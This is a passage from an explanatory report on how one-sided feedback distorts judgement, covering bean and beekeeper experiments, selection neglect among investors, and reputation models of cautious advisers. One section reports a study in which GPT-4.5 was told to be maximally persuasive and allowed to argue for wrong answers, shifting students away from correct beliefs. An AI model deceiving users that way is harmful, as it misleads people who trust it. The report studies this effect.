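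Picking an option *because* of its record also pushes the estimate up, since the best of several similar records is probably partly due to luck. Shin and colleagues proved that this happens with lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best of several options. It stops once it has tried one option far more than the rest, and reports that one. The reported option's average is too high in expectation, even though the algorithm's sampling alone would make it too low. Similarly, a firm that tries several advisers and keeps the one with the best record may expect too much of that adviser, while still underrating those it gave up on early.

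### Beans and strangers

To test whether people show the bias, psychologists have varied what people learn about the options they refuse. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004), 88 students played a computer game in which they survived by eating beans. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles. Some added 10 units of energy and others took 10 away, and players found out which only by eating them.

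After seeing each of 36 beans three times, the students classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. Guessing would have scored 50%. During the game, they had learned to stop eating bad beans, but the share of good beans they ate hardly changed.

Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment with 208 students to test whether people learn the bad beans better simply because they pay more attention to bad news. Half the students also found out what each refused bean would have done. If bad news were more memorable, these students should still have learned the bad beans better, but they learned good and bad beans equally well. The gap appeared only among students who got no information about refused beans.

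Between rounds of a third experiment, some of the 130 students solved mazes in which an animal was looking for food, and others solved mazes in which it was fleeing a predator. The game was also described to the food group in terms of gains and to the predator group in terms of losses. The food group accepted 69% of beans, compared with 56% for the predator group, and had a smaller gap between good and bad beans. When the analysis controlled for how many beans each student had accepted, the manipulation had no further effect on the gap.

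Missing results can't explain all of the students' pessimism. Even students who had seen the effect of every bean in the game tended to call new beans bad when they were equally similar to known good and known bad ones.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, ran a similar test with people instead of beans. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game played for money. One group learned how every stranger had behaved, another learned this only about the strangers they had trusted, and a third got no feedback.

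PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, a summary of the study, reports that participants expected 52% of the strangers to share their winnings, but 80% did. Paying participants for accurate estimates did not stop them from being too cynical. Learning about every stranger reduced cynicism compared with both other groups.

Members of the third group were cynical without having received any feedback in the experiment, so they must have brought their cynicism with them. The experiment thus shows that one-sided feedback fails to correct distrust. It could not show whether one-sided feedback in everyday life created the distrust in the first place.

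### Learning traps

In all the theoretical examples so far, the learner had some bad luck. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, showed that people can get stuck even when chance plays no part. They asked 101 people to play a beekeeper deciding whether to harvest honey from each hive. The bees varied in four features, such as stripes or spots and single or double wings, which made 16 varieties. Only bees with one particular combination of two of these features were dangerous. Harvesting from friendly bees earned 2 cents, and a sting cost 10 cents.

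Suppose the dangerous bees are those with both stripes and double wings. A player who gets stung may conclude that stripes are the warning sign and avoid every striped hive from then on. Half of those hives are harmless, but the player never visits them to find out. The rule seems to work well because it is correct for 12 of the 16 varieties and prevents every sting, but it gives up a third of the available honey.

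After 64 visits, players who had seen results only for the hives they harvested made the right choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for players who had also learned about the hives they avoided. The first group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule more closely, so they had not merely been guessing more. On average, they estimated that 35.8% of hives were dangerous, while the other group estimated 28.2% and the true figure was 25%, though the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. The better-informed players did not earn significantly more, partly because a few of them harvested nearly everything and were stung often.

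Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a computer model of how people learn categories. The model fell into the trap when it got results only for the hives it chose to harvest, but not when it got the same number of results from hives picked at random. The trap therefore came from *which* results were missing, and more results from hives the model chose would not have helped.

A manager could make the same mistake with an adviser who is reliable except about new products in foreign markets. After two failures abroad, the manager ignores the adviser's recommendations on all products in foreign markets, including existing ones, where the advice would have been good. Rich and Gureckis also mention some experiments suggesting that people who get no feedback remember the outcome they expected as if it had happened. If so, the manager would count each ignored recommendation as another failure.

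Warning signs and nudges may not be enough to prevent this. *The limits of learning* (2018), by the same two researchers, reports that people still fell into the trap after several changes to the task that should have helped. Slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) summarise one version, in which people decided whether to open packages. Most of their choices suggested that they attended to only one of the two features when they saw results just for the packages they opened, and to both when they saw every result. Children seem to do better than adults. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and understood the task more accurately afterwards.

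### Is it only caution?

A rival explanation, known as error management theory, is that distrust protects people from harmful mistakes. If trusting a cheat does much more harm than missing an honest partner, people may do well to be overly suspicious. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* describes this idea in connection with later work by Fetchenhauer and colleagues.

Refusing to trust can be justified when people lose more from betrayal than they gain from honesty. If honoured trust gains 2 and betrayed trust loses 10, trusting has a positive expected return only when the chance of honesty is above 10/12, or 83%. A sensible person would then turn down a stranger who is 80% likely to be honest. But the unequal payoffs don't justify believing that the chance is 52%, and Fetchenhauer and Dunning's participants held such beliefs even when they were paid to be accurate.

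Fazio and colleagues tested the role of payoffs directly in a fourth experiment. For some of the 137 students, good beans gained 10 points and bad ones lost 2, so a bean was worth trying if it had more than a 17% chance of being good. For the others, good beans gained 2 and bad ones lost 10, which raised the threshold to 83%. The first group tried more beans, 73% against 63%. It still learned the bad beans better than the good ones, though by a smaller margin than the second group. If the students' misjudgements were just sensible caution, the first group should have made few mistakes about good beans, because each one meant missing 10 points, while a mistake about a bad bean lost only 2.

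The harm from mistakes and the lack of results therefore seem to work together. When mistakes are more harmful, people try fewer things, so they have fewer chances to discover that they were too pessimistic. Caution may start the distrust, and the lack of results then keeps it going after the reasons for caution have gone. This account also fits the finding that full feedback helps, since showing people what a refused bean would have done supplies the missing result without changing how harmful a bad bean is.

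### How strong is the effect?

Rich and Gureckis call the simple version of the effect, with one uncertain option, surprisingly difficult to produce in the laboratory. One possible reason is that people seem to understand that trying something has value as information, which partly protects them from too much distrust. In the first round of their experiment, players who could learn about a hive only by harvesting it harvested more than players who learned about every hive whether or not they harvested it.

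*The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results from two preregistered experiments, with 300 and 301 participants. People drew balls from two bags with identical contents. The researchers first showed them 12 draws from one bag and only 4 from the other, which led many to believe that the more familiar bag held more of the common colour. Participants then made 84 draws of their own, choosing a bag each time. Neither bag was a safe action in the sense used here, because drawing from either gave information about it. But people learned nothing from the bag they passed over.

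In the first experiment a ball either won points or did nothing, and in the second it either lost points or did nothing. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more of the common colour people thought the familiar bag held.

| | Before choosing freely | After 84 free draws |
|---|---|---|
| Gains, good outcome common | 10 | 4 |
| Gains, good outcome rare | 13 | 2 |
| Losses, good outcome common | 9 | 7 |
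| Losses, good outcome rare | 14 | 1 |

Only the 7 is statistically distinguishable from zero at the end. People kept their mistaken belief when they were trying to avoid losses and usually succeeded. Someone who avoids a loss three times out of four has little reason to check the other bag.

Vanlooy and colleagues conclude that false beliefs last longer when people are avoiding harm than when they are pursuing rewards. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because chance could easily produce the gap between 4 and 7 points, and they tested the two settings in separate experiments. Their failure to find a lasting bias with gains is still informative, because an earlier experiment by Harris and colleagues found one when people could both win and lose points.

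Outside the laboratory, the effect may be stronger where people share their impressions. Customers avoid products with poor ratings, so a product that gets a few unlucky early reviews attracts fewer of the buyers whose reviews could correct them. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) call this the collective hot stove effect and tested their model of it with an online experiment and more than 160 million ratings from sites including Amazon and Yelp. Similarly, an adviser who loses one client through bad luck can still prove themselves to others, unless the disappointed client talks to those others and puts them off.

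## When does the same record produce too much confidence?

People who give up on an adviser after a few bad results end up trusting that adviser too little. A one-sided record can also make people trust too much if they treat the cases that went ahead as typical of all cases. Economists and psychologists call this error selection neglect.

In the example of the 1,000 proposals, 90% of the launched proposals succeeded, but only 70% would have succeeded if all had been launched. A manager who assumes the 90% rate applies to proposals in general might drop the adviser and launch all 1,000, expecting 900 successes and 100 failures, a net gain of 800 units. The real result would be 700 successes and 300 failures, a net gain of 400. Following the adviser would have gained 480.

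The adviser was right about 540 launched proposals and 240 stopped ones, or 78% of the total. Another manager might conclude from the 90% success rate among launched proposals that the adviser is right 90% of the time. An adviser who chose at random in a business where 90% of proposals are good would leave the same record and be right only 58% of the time.

These two mistakes contradict each other. If the adviser's skill produced the 90% success rate, the stopped proposals must be worse than the launched ones, so fewer than 90% of all proposals would succeed. One person can still make both mistakes on different occasions, crediting the adviser when renewing the contract and the market when planning an expansion.

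### How it differs from distrust

Distrust comes from stopping too early, and it can arise even when the results are not skewed, as it did for the four learners who tried an option worth 0. In selection neglect, the results are skewed because someone with useful information chose which cases would have a result. A few extra tries would correct many distrustful learners, but more data selected the same way would not correct selection neglect. Another 10,000 launches picked by the same adviser from the same pool would still succeed 90% of the time.

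The same history can lead some people to underrate an option and others to overrate it. Two of the four learners quit after one try, and they underrate the option because they stopped. The other two tried again and ended with estimates of +1 and 0. A newcomer who asks only those two will hear an average of +0.5 and overrate the option, because the learners who quit are no longer around to ask.

### Why poor judgement can feel reliable

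The "illusion of validity" is confidence in a judgement that predicts little or nothing. Einhorn and Hogarth published a formal model of it in 1978 and summarised the model in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). An employer gets feedback only on the people hired, and that feedback may be favourable even if the employer can't tell good candidates from bad ones.

One reason is a high base rate, meaning that most applicants would do well anyway, as with the adviser who drew lots. Another is the selection ratio, the share of cases accepted. Suppose an adviser sorts 1,000 proposals into ten equal groups, with true success rates rising in four-point steps from 52% to 88%. A firm that launches the best six groups sees a success rate of 78%, and a firm that launches only the best group sees 88%. The stricter firm has the more impressive record, although the adviser sorted the proposals equally well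 for both. It also refused 900 proposals, of which 612 would have succeeded. If a success gains as much as a failure loses, even the worst group was worth launching, because 52% of its proposals would have succeeded.

Acting on a judgement can also produce the success that seems to confirm it. An employer might choose people at random, give each one an excellent mentor, and find that 80% do well. The rejected applicants would have done equally well with the same mentor, but the employer never sees that. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip generously and gives those customers better service. If better service brings bigger tips, his predictions come true whether or not he can tell who is generous.

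The waiter could test his judgement by giving poor service to some of the people he expects to tip well, and good service to some he doesn't. If his judgement is accurate, though, he will lose money on the test. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people would always choose to run such a test, even if they understood the problem. In their model, overconfidence in poor judgement persisted under a wide range of conditions.

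A record can also look better than it is when people remember expected outcomes as if they had happened. The psychologists Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist proposed this idea in 2007 and called it constructivist coding. A manager who shelves 400 proposals because they seem likely to fail would remember them all as failures. The remembered record would then contain 540 successes and 460 failures, and the adviser would appear to have been right 94% of the time.

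This manager would also underestimate the share of all proposals that are good, at 54%, whereas someone who generalises from the launched proposals would overestimate it, at 90%. Filling in the missing outcomes need not lead to bad decisions. Participants in the 2007 study did no worse after selective feedback than after full feedback. The habit works well as long as people's expectations are accurate, but they get no warning when those expectations are wrong.

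### Learning from other people's investments

The economist Philippe Jehiel published a model of selection neglect among investors in 2018. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, turned it into a laboratory game with three ten-sided dice. A project succeeds if the dice add up to at least 22. Investing costs €1 and returns €3.40 if the project succeeds, so it is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 29%. Each investor sees only one of the dice before deciding. If that die shows *s*, the chance of success is

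(*s*² − *s*) / 200,

which is 28% for an 8 and 36% for a 9. An investor who works this out invests only on a 9 or a 10.

A naive investor estimates a new project's chance of success from the success rate of past projects that had the same number on her die. But her file contains only projects that other people invested in, and they invested because a different die, which she can't see, was high. The projects on file therefore tend to have higher hidden dice than the new project.

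The naive investors' choices then become part of the record that the next ones consult. In Jehiel's equilibrium, everyone invests on a 6 or higher, and the resulting record leads newcomers to do the same. Suppose the other investors already follow this rule, and consider the projects on file that show a 6 on the newcomer's die. The die that the earlier investor saw must be between 6 and 10, and the third die can be anything. Of the 50 equally likely combinations, 15 bring the total to at least 22. The newcomer therefore sees a success rate of 30%, just high enough to invest, although the true chance for a new project showing a 6 is 15%.

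Naive investors thus take on half of all projects when they should take on a fifth. With these payoffs, they lose about 1.4 cents per investment on average, while an investor who waits for a 9 or a 10 gains about 38 cents.

In the model, naive investors also make worse decisions when other investors are more skilled, because they learn from the others' successes without accounting for how those projects were chosen. If everyone else invested only on a 9 or a 10, 35% of the filed projects showing a 5 would have succeeded. A naive newcomer would then invest on a 5, even though the true chance of success is 10%.

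The bias should disappear, however, if all the investors see the same die. The earlier investor then acted only on the number in the file, so the filed projects with that number are typical of all projects with that number. The earlier investor's die is an unobserved confounder only when investors see different dice, so with a shared die, outcomes are missing at random.

Barron and colleagues tested these predictions with 192 people in Berlin. They explained exactly how the dice determined success, and participants had to answer seven questions correctly before starting. Participants could therefore have worked out the chances without the record, but they relied on it and invested too often. The bias disappeared when all the members of a group saw the same die. It grew worse when the researchers replaced one of the three members with a computer that could see all three dice and invested only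 in successes.

A second experiment, run online, measured how naive each person was about selection. Participants chose whether to invest after seeing selected results, and also chose among lotteries with stated probabilities. One lottery used the correct probabilities for the investment, and another used the probabilities that someone who ignored selection would infer. The researchers inferred each person's beliefs from which lottery choices their investments resembled more closely. An overwhelming majority were at least partly naive. A simpler rule for generating the results reduced the error, but a substantial amount remained.

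Entrepreneurs tend to overestimate their chances, and Jehiel's model offers an explanation that doesn't depend on vanity or wishful thinking. They may be learning from businesses that somebody thought worth starting. The dice experiments show that this mechanism can produce overoptimism, but not how much of entrepreneurs' overoptimism it explains. Experience may offer little protection. Barron and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Koehler and Mercer in which both novice and expert investors failed to allow for fund companies advertising only their best-performing funds.

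### When a person's own choices shape the record

In the dice game, participants learned from other people's projects. In *Endogenous sample selection* (Esponda and Vespa, 2018), participants' own decisions also affected which results they saw. In each of 100 rounds, a participant and two computers voted between a risky project and a safe one, and the majority decided. The risky project paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad. The safe one paid a known amount that changed each round. Participants found out whether the risky project was good only if it won the vote.

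The risky project was good 25% of the time, but participants did not know this rate. In the main version, both computers always voted for the risky project when it was good, and each voted for it a third of the time when it was bad. In 36 typical rounds, the project is good in 9 and bad in 27. The computers' votes alone are enough for it to win in all 9 good rounds and in the 3 bad rounds where both computers make a mistake. In 12 other bad rounds, the computers disagree and the participant's vote decides. In the remaining 12, both computers vote for the safe project and nobody learns anything.

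| How often the participant votes for the risky project | Good projects seen | Bad projects seen | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Half the time | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Always | 9 | 15 | 37.5% |

All three records make the risky project look better than it is, and the most cautious voter's record overstates its quality the most. A participant's vote for the risky project changes the result only when the project is bad, so the best policy is to always vote for the safe one.

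A participant could discover this without any theory by looking only at the rounds that their own vote had decided. Every risky project in those rounds was bad, but almost nobody noticed. On average, the risky project was good in 56% of the rounds where participants saw its quality, and they estimated at the end that it was good 48% of the time. When Esponda and Vespa asked about the rounds that the participant's own vote had decided, the average answer was 45%, while the correct answer was zero. Only three of the 66 participants in this version correctly explained the best policy.

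In a comparison version, the computers voted at random, so the results were representative. Participants saw that about 25% of the projects were good and estimated the share at 31%. They were evidently paying attention and could learn from the results when the sample was fair.

Participants in the main version were still less reckless than complete neglect would predict. They were more likely to change their strategy after a round that their own vote had decided, and Esponda and Vespa estimate that the typical participant gave such rounds four to five times as much weight as others. This partly corrected the error, apparently without participants understanding why. They also had little incentive to do better, since a completely naive strategy earned about 94% as much as the best one. Larger losses might have made people think harder, but the same small incentives were enough for people to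 learn from the fair sample.

### Judging advisers when the truth never comes out

In the following experiments, some participants received no feedback on whether advice was right, whatever they did with it. A manager with one-sided feedback can find out more by launching, but these participants could not find out more by choosing differently. The experiments are relevant mainly to how people might judge the "stop" advice that they obey.

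One available clue is how often the adviser agrees with one's own opinion. If two people answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies *a* and *p*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*).

If a person is right 71% of the time, an adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with them on 63% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. Agreement is evidence of accuracy, but a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only about an 8-point difference in agreement. If the person is only guessing, every such adviser agrees half the time, so agreement is no evidence of accuracy. Agreement is also misleading if the adviser shares the person's biases or tries to please them.

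*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine online experiments on how people use this clue, with data from 360 participants. People judged which of two boxes contained more dots, or answered questions about the dates of historical events. They first received advice from two computer-generated advisers in turn, and later chose which one to hear from. The table gives the average share of choices that went to the first-named adviser.

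| Choice of adviser | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeable over less agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeable | 54% | 49% | 83% |

Without feedback, people preferred the adviser who agreed with them more, even though the two were equally accurate in the dots task. With feedback, people strongly preferred an accurate adviser to one who merely agreed. It is less clear whether feedback removes the preference for agreement when advisers are similarly accurate, because the difference between 63% and 52% could be due to chance.

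Without feedback, participants chose the agreeable and accurate advisers about equally often on average, although Jaquiery and Yeung had expected them to prefer the agreeable one. Some participants always chose the accurate adviser and others always chose the agreeable one, so it would be too strong to say that people simply want advisers who agree with them. A manager who can't check an adviser's "stops" may still value those that confirmed an existing doubt more than those that came as a surprise, even though the surprising ones are where the adviser could have added something.

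### Assistants that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the correct answer in one group and always for the wrong one in the other. It agreed with the student's original answer exactly twice in both groups, so students couldn't judge its accuracy by how often it agreed with them.

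The fifth conversation tested how much students now trusted the assistant. In the third experiment, which had 420 students, this conversation was about a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had no conversation and received only a one-line hint naming that answer. The table shows how often students switched to the wrong answer.

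| | Assistant previously right | Assistant previously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who had learned the correct answer after each conversation were much less likely to follow an assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, the assistant's history made no reliable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students who felt unsure about the last question adopted the assistant's answer about 90% of the time, whether it had previously been right or wrong. Even after feedback had exposed four of the assistant's errors, 61% of students still followed it on questions they felt unsure about.

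The students were somewhat able to recognize bad arguments. In the first conversation, about a question they felt sure about, the assistant changed the minds of 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. But without feedback, resisting a false claim did not make them warier of the assistant later.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and falls only when people see evidence of mistakes. Their third experiment suggests that trust can also grow. When the assistant had a record of correct answers, 67% of students who had seen those answers confirmed abandoned an answer they had been confident in, compared with 38% of students who had not. The assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was told to be as persuasive as possible and was allowed to give false information. The figures therefore show how vulnerable people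 are to a deceptive assistant, but they are little evidence of how often ordinary assistants mislead people.

People can also start with high trust in sources other than AI. In *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025), people learning about fictional news sources began by assuming the sources were helpful. Participants in the trust game, by contrast, initially expected strangers to be less honest than they were. If people see no results, they may keep their initial trust or distrust.

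With full feedback, the 123 participants in the first of Schulz and colleagues' experiments learned to pay less attention to a source that reported at random, to do the opposite of what a consistently misleading source recommended, and to discount a source that leaned towards one of two policies. With noisier feedback, people could still learn about sources but struggled to notice such a lean. An adviser who says "stop" too readily has this kind of lean, and a manager who obeys gets no feedback on the "stop" advice, which is the feedback that would reveal it.

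## How does an adviser who cares about reputation respond?

The advisers in the examples so far said what they believed. But an adviser who knows that nobody can check a "stop" has a reason to say it more often. Economists study this with models in which the adviser wants a good reputation, meaning that others think she probably has high ability. Their mathematical results show when such an adviser would distort her advice, but not how often real advisers do.

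### Advising against a project she believes in

Camara and her co-author Nicolas Dupuis give the example of a film critic who admires a film by a little-known director. If she recommends it, her readers will see it and find out whether she was right, but if she pans it, few will see it and be able to disagree with her. A referee who advises a journal to reject a paper is in a similar position, because an unpublished paper stays obscure.

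In their model, a product is either good or bad, and an expert receives a private signal about which it is. An able expert's signal is right more often than a poor expert's, but neither she nor her audience knows which kind she is. After hearing her advice, people decide whether to try the product. The more confident they are that it is good, the more of them try it and the more everyone learns about its quality. The audience then revises its opinion of the expert, who cares only about that opinion.

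Suppose people initially give a new product a 40% chance of being good. The expert advising them is equally likely to be able or poor. Able experts are right 90% of the time and poor ones 60%. People try the product if they think its chance of being good is at least 25%, and everyone then learns whether it is. Otherwise, nobody finds out.

The expert receives a favourable indication, which raises her own estimate to 67%. If she recommends the product and it proves good, her reputation rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If it proves bad, her reputation falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. On average she can expect

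0.67 × 0.6 + 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.47.

If she advises against the product instead, an audience that thinks she is honest lowers its estimate to 18%, and nobody tries it. The audience then thinks it 82% likely that she was right, which gives her a reputation of

0.82 × 0.6 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.53.

She therefore does better by advising against a product that she thinks is probably good. Her reputation rises even though nobody observes an outcome, because her advice matches what people already believed. If the audience always learned the truth, the same false advice would leave her with an expected reputation of only 0.33, so she would be honest.

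An audience that understands her incentives won't take her advice at face value. Camara and Dupuis show that in cases like this one she can't communicate anything, so people keep their initial 40% estimate. With these numbers, she can give honest advice only about products that people initially rate between 50% and 75%. If the truth always came out, the range would be 25% to 75%. Products that people initially doubt lose out, which is why Camara and Dupuis call the effect a barrier to entry.

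### When a better reputation makes advice less credible

Now suppose the expert has only a one-in-six chance of being able, which lowers her expected accuracy from 75% to 65%. When she advises against the product, the audience lowers its estimate only from 40% to 26%. That estimate is still high enough for people to try the product, so they will learn the truth whatever she says. She gains nothing by lying and reports her indication honestly.

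The better-regarded expert can't do the same, because people trust her enough to stay away when she tells them to. Camara and Dupuis call this the guru effect. It arises only if people initially think the product is more likely to be bad than good, but would be willing to try it at some probability of being good below one half.

### The borderline recommendation

The critic in the first example gained by agreeing with popular opinion. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2026) studies a case without that advantage. Good and bad projects are equally common, and able and weak advisers say "stop" equally often. Saying "stop" therefore doesn't change the adviser's reputation, but the adviser is still too cautious.

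In the model, the adviser sees a signal between 0 and 1, where higher is more favourable, and says "go" if it exceeds a cutoff. Suppose an able adviser's signal has a precision of 0.8 and a weak adviser's has a precision of 0.2, where 0 means the signal is worthless. The adviser is equally likely to be able or weak, and doesn't know which she is. With a cutoff of 0.5, an able adviser approves 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, while a weak adviser approves 55% of good projects and 45% of bad ones. The table shows what would happen if each kind judged 100 good projects and 100 bad ones.

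| | Able adviser | Weak adviser | Reputation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go" and success | 70 | 55 | 70/125 = 0.56 |
| "Go" and failure | 30 | 45 | 30/75 = 0.40 |
| "Stop" | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |

Of the 200 approved projects, 125 (62.5%) succeed. The adviser's average reputation after a "go" is 0.625 × 0.56 + 0.375 × 0.40 = 0.50, so approving projects does not harm her reputation on average.

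But an adviser whose signal is right at the cutoff knows that her project has only a 50% chance. Her expected reputation after saying "go" is

0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.48,

compared with 0.50 for saying "stop". Other people can't see how confident she was, so they interpret her result as if her project had been a typical approved one, when she knows it is a borderline one.

If ρ is her current reputation, *h* and *l* are the two precisions, *b* is their average weighted by ρ, and *z* is the cutoff, her expected loss of reputation is

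ρ(1 − ρ)(*h* − *l*) *b* *z*(1 − *z*) / (1 − *b*²*z*²),

which comes to 0.02 here. If her reputation were 0.9, the loss would be only about 0.012, because one result does little to change a settled opinion. In this respect a well-regarded adviser has less reason to be cautious, which is the opposite of the guru effect. Yet in an earlier version of the paper, Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, in *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias*, found conditions under which stock analysts demand stronger evidence before saying "buy" as their reputations grow. There seems to be no general rule about whether fame makes advisers more timid.

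Suppose the adviser gains 0.4 when a project succeeds, loses 0.4 when it fails, and values a full unit of reputation at 1. A project is worth launching if its chance of success is above 50%, but concern for her reputation leads her to say "go" only above 52.5%, so about 5 in every 100 projects are worth launching but don't go ahead. Her caution makes her advice worse, yet it improves her visible record by raising the success rate of launched projects from 62.5% to 63.8%.

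This caution doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, unlike the motive described in *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022). In that model, an expert can give a blanket recommendation, such as telling everyone to take a treatment, or say under what conditions to take it. The conditional advice is more accurate if the expert is competent, and its result is evidence of whether he is. Since he has no private doubts about the particular case, he expects the same reputation on average from either kind of advice. He avoids conditional advice, though it is more useful, only if his payoff from reputation is sufficiently concave, meaning that a gain in reputation benefits him less than an equal loss hurts him.

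A similar problem arises when an expert will keep his job as long as his reputation doesn't fall. A blanket recommendation makes the job certain, while a testable one puts it at risk, so he gives testable advice only if the wage is low enough. Davies points out that the client could fix this by making it clear that the expert will keep the job, or that he will lose it, whatever happens, because he would then have nothing to gain by avoiding the test.

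### Paying the adviser after a failure

A success bonus might seem the natural way to make an adviser bolder. Lukyanov and colleagues prove that it is cheaper to pay her when a project fails. Let *c* be the chance of success at which the firm wants her to start saying "go", and let *D* be how much better off she would be saying "stop" at that point. The cheapest arrangement pays nothing after a success or a "stop", and

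*D* / (1 − *c*)

after a failure. A borderline adviser expects to fail with probability 1 − *c*, so the promise is worth exactly *D* to her.

In the example, *c* is 0.5 and *D* is 0.02, so the failure payment is 0.04. A success bonus would have to be *D*/*c*, which is also 0.04. But the firm would pay the bonus on the 62.5% of launches that succeed, and the failure payment on only the 37.5% that fail. A borderline adviser thinks success and failure are equally likely, so the firm must promise her two units to raise her expected pay from launching by one. This costs an average of 1.25 units per launch as a success bonus (2 × 0.625), and 0.75 as a failure payment (2 × 0.375).

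Most of the bonus money goes to confident advisers who would have said "go" anyway, while the failure payment goes more often to advisers who were in doubt, whose behaviour the firm is trying to change. This difference holds for any spread of confidence, because approved projects are always better on average than the borderline project.

In the example, paying for failure does not encourage the adviser to recommend bad projects, because a failure takes 0.4 from her directly and lowers her reputation, while the payment returns only 0.04. Lukyanov and colleagues need to assume that she gains enough from a successful project herself, which with these numbers means more than 0.3. They also leave out effort. An adviser who has to work hard to assess a project might put in less effort if failure paid better, and a firm would have to weigh that against the saving.

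The cost advantage also applies only to payments on top of a fixed salary. If the firm can lower the salary to offset any payment it promises after a failure or a success, the two schemes may cost the same in total. The protection doesn't have to be cash. A guarantee that one failed project won't end her contract would work the same way, as would a rule that her reviewers judge whether a decision was reasonable when she made it.

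### Why a sensible firm leaves some caution in place

Most firms would find it hard to explain paying someone whose project has just failed, and some may limit such payments. Lukyanov and colleagues show that a firm with a limit should pay up to it after failures, then add a success bonus to make up the rest. If the limit in the example were 0.01, the firm would also need a success bonus of 0.03, and the cost per launch would rise from 0.015 to 0.0225. Because of this added cost, the firm may settle for more cautious advice. Two firms with equally good advisers can thus take different amounts of risk just because one limits payments after failure.

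Even without a limit, the firm should not remove all of the excess caution. At a cutoff of exactly 50%, the borderline project is worth nothing on average, so the firm loses almost nothing by dropping it. Accepting slightly more caution lets the firm reduce the payment on every failure, and if the increase in caution is small enough, this saving is always larger than the loss.

Lukyanov and colleagues calculate the best compromise for a firm that gains or loses 10 units on each project. The firm pays the adviser about 0.028 per failure, and she says "go" when she is at least 50.8% sure. The share of projects that are worth launching but never go ahead falls from about 5% to 1.5%. Reaching the same cutoff with a success bonus would cost the firm about 64% more. So a firm may be managing its advisers well even if they seem slightly too cautious.

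### Keeping a veto confidential

Many organisations have a second person check a recommendation before acting on it. Suppose this reviewer vetoes some bad projects but never a good one. If outsiders see the veto, they learn that the adviser recommended a bad project, just as they would if it had failed. Her reputation drops to 0.40 in both cases, so the review saves the firm money but doesn't reduce her fear for her reputation.

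If the firm keeps the veto confidential, outsiders see only that no launch took place and can't tell whether the adviser said "stop" or the reviewer overruled her. If the reviewer catches 4% of the bad projects she recommends, her reputation after a veto is 0.499 instead of 0.40. Lukyanov and colleagues show that confidential review therefore reduces the failure payment she needs by more than open review does.

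This works only while the adviser needs encouragement to say "go". A reviewer who catches more bad projects also spares her more of her own losses, and eventually she becomes too willing to say it. At the best cutoff in the example, she reaches that point when a confidential reviewer catches about 5% of bad projects, or when an open one catches about 7%. Beyond that, the firm would have to pay her to hold back, and confidentiality could make this more expensive. The result is therefore a weak argument for confidentiality in general.

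*When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2010) describes how a second opinion can backfire. In its model, some experts are perfectly informed, others are less informed, and each expert knows which he is. If half are perfectly informed and the rest are right 60% of the time, a less informed expert reports only two in three of his favourable signals about a reform. He suppresses the others because a mistaken recommendation would reveal that he is less informed.

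Now suppose the government will cancel the reform unless a second opinion supports it, and the second opinion supports 80% of sound reforms and no unsound ones. A cancelled reform might have been sound, so cancellation doesn't prove the expert wrong. He now passes on about 88% of his favourable signals. If his information is good, the government benefits from hearing more of it. But if it is poor and starting a reform is expensive, a second opinion of middling quality can leave the government worse off than having none.

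### When heeding a warning hides whether it was right

An adviser can also escape judgement when people carry out a project *because* they believe her warning about it. For example, the footbridge built with twice the steel stayed up, but that was no evidence about the engineer's advice. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) examines how an adviser might exploit this over a series of projects.

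The adviser can release a project with a warning that it is difficult, or withhold the project. If she releases it, a worker chooses how to do it. The standard method is cheap and fails exactly when the warning is correct, so a failure improves the adviser's reputation. The intensive method is expensive and always works, so its success doesn't show whether the warning was correct. In this report's terms, the standard method is the risky action and the intensive method is the safe one.

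Each worker does one project and leaves. The next worker can learn the standard method only by taking part while the current worker uses it. If nobody uses it for one round, the know-how is lost, and the next worker would need a little extra effort to work it out again.

In the numerical example, an able adviser's warnings are correct 75% of the time and a weak adviser's 60%. A finished project is worth 1, the standard method costs 0.10 and the intensive method costs 0.76. Working out the standard method again costs another 0.01. The standard method becomes less attractive as people believe the warning more strongly. A worker who already knows the standard method uses it as long as the adviser's reputation is below 0.40, while a worker who would have to work it out again uses it only below 0.33.

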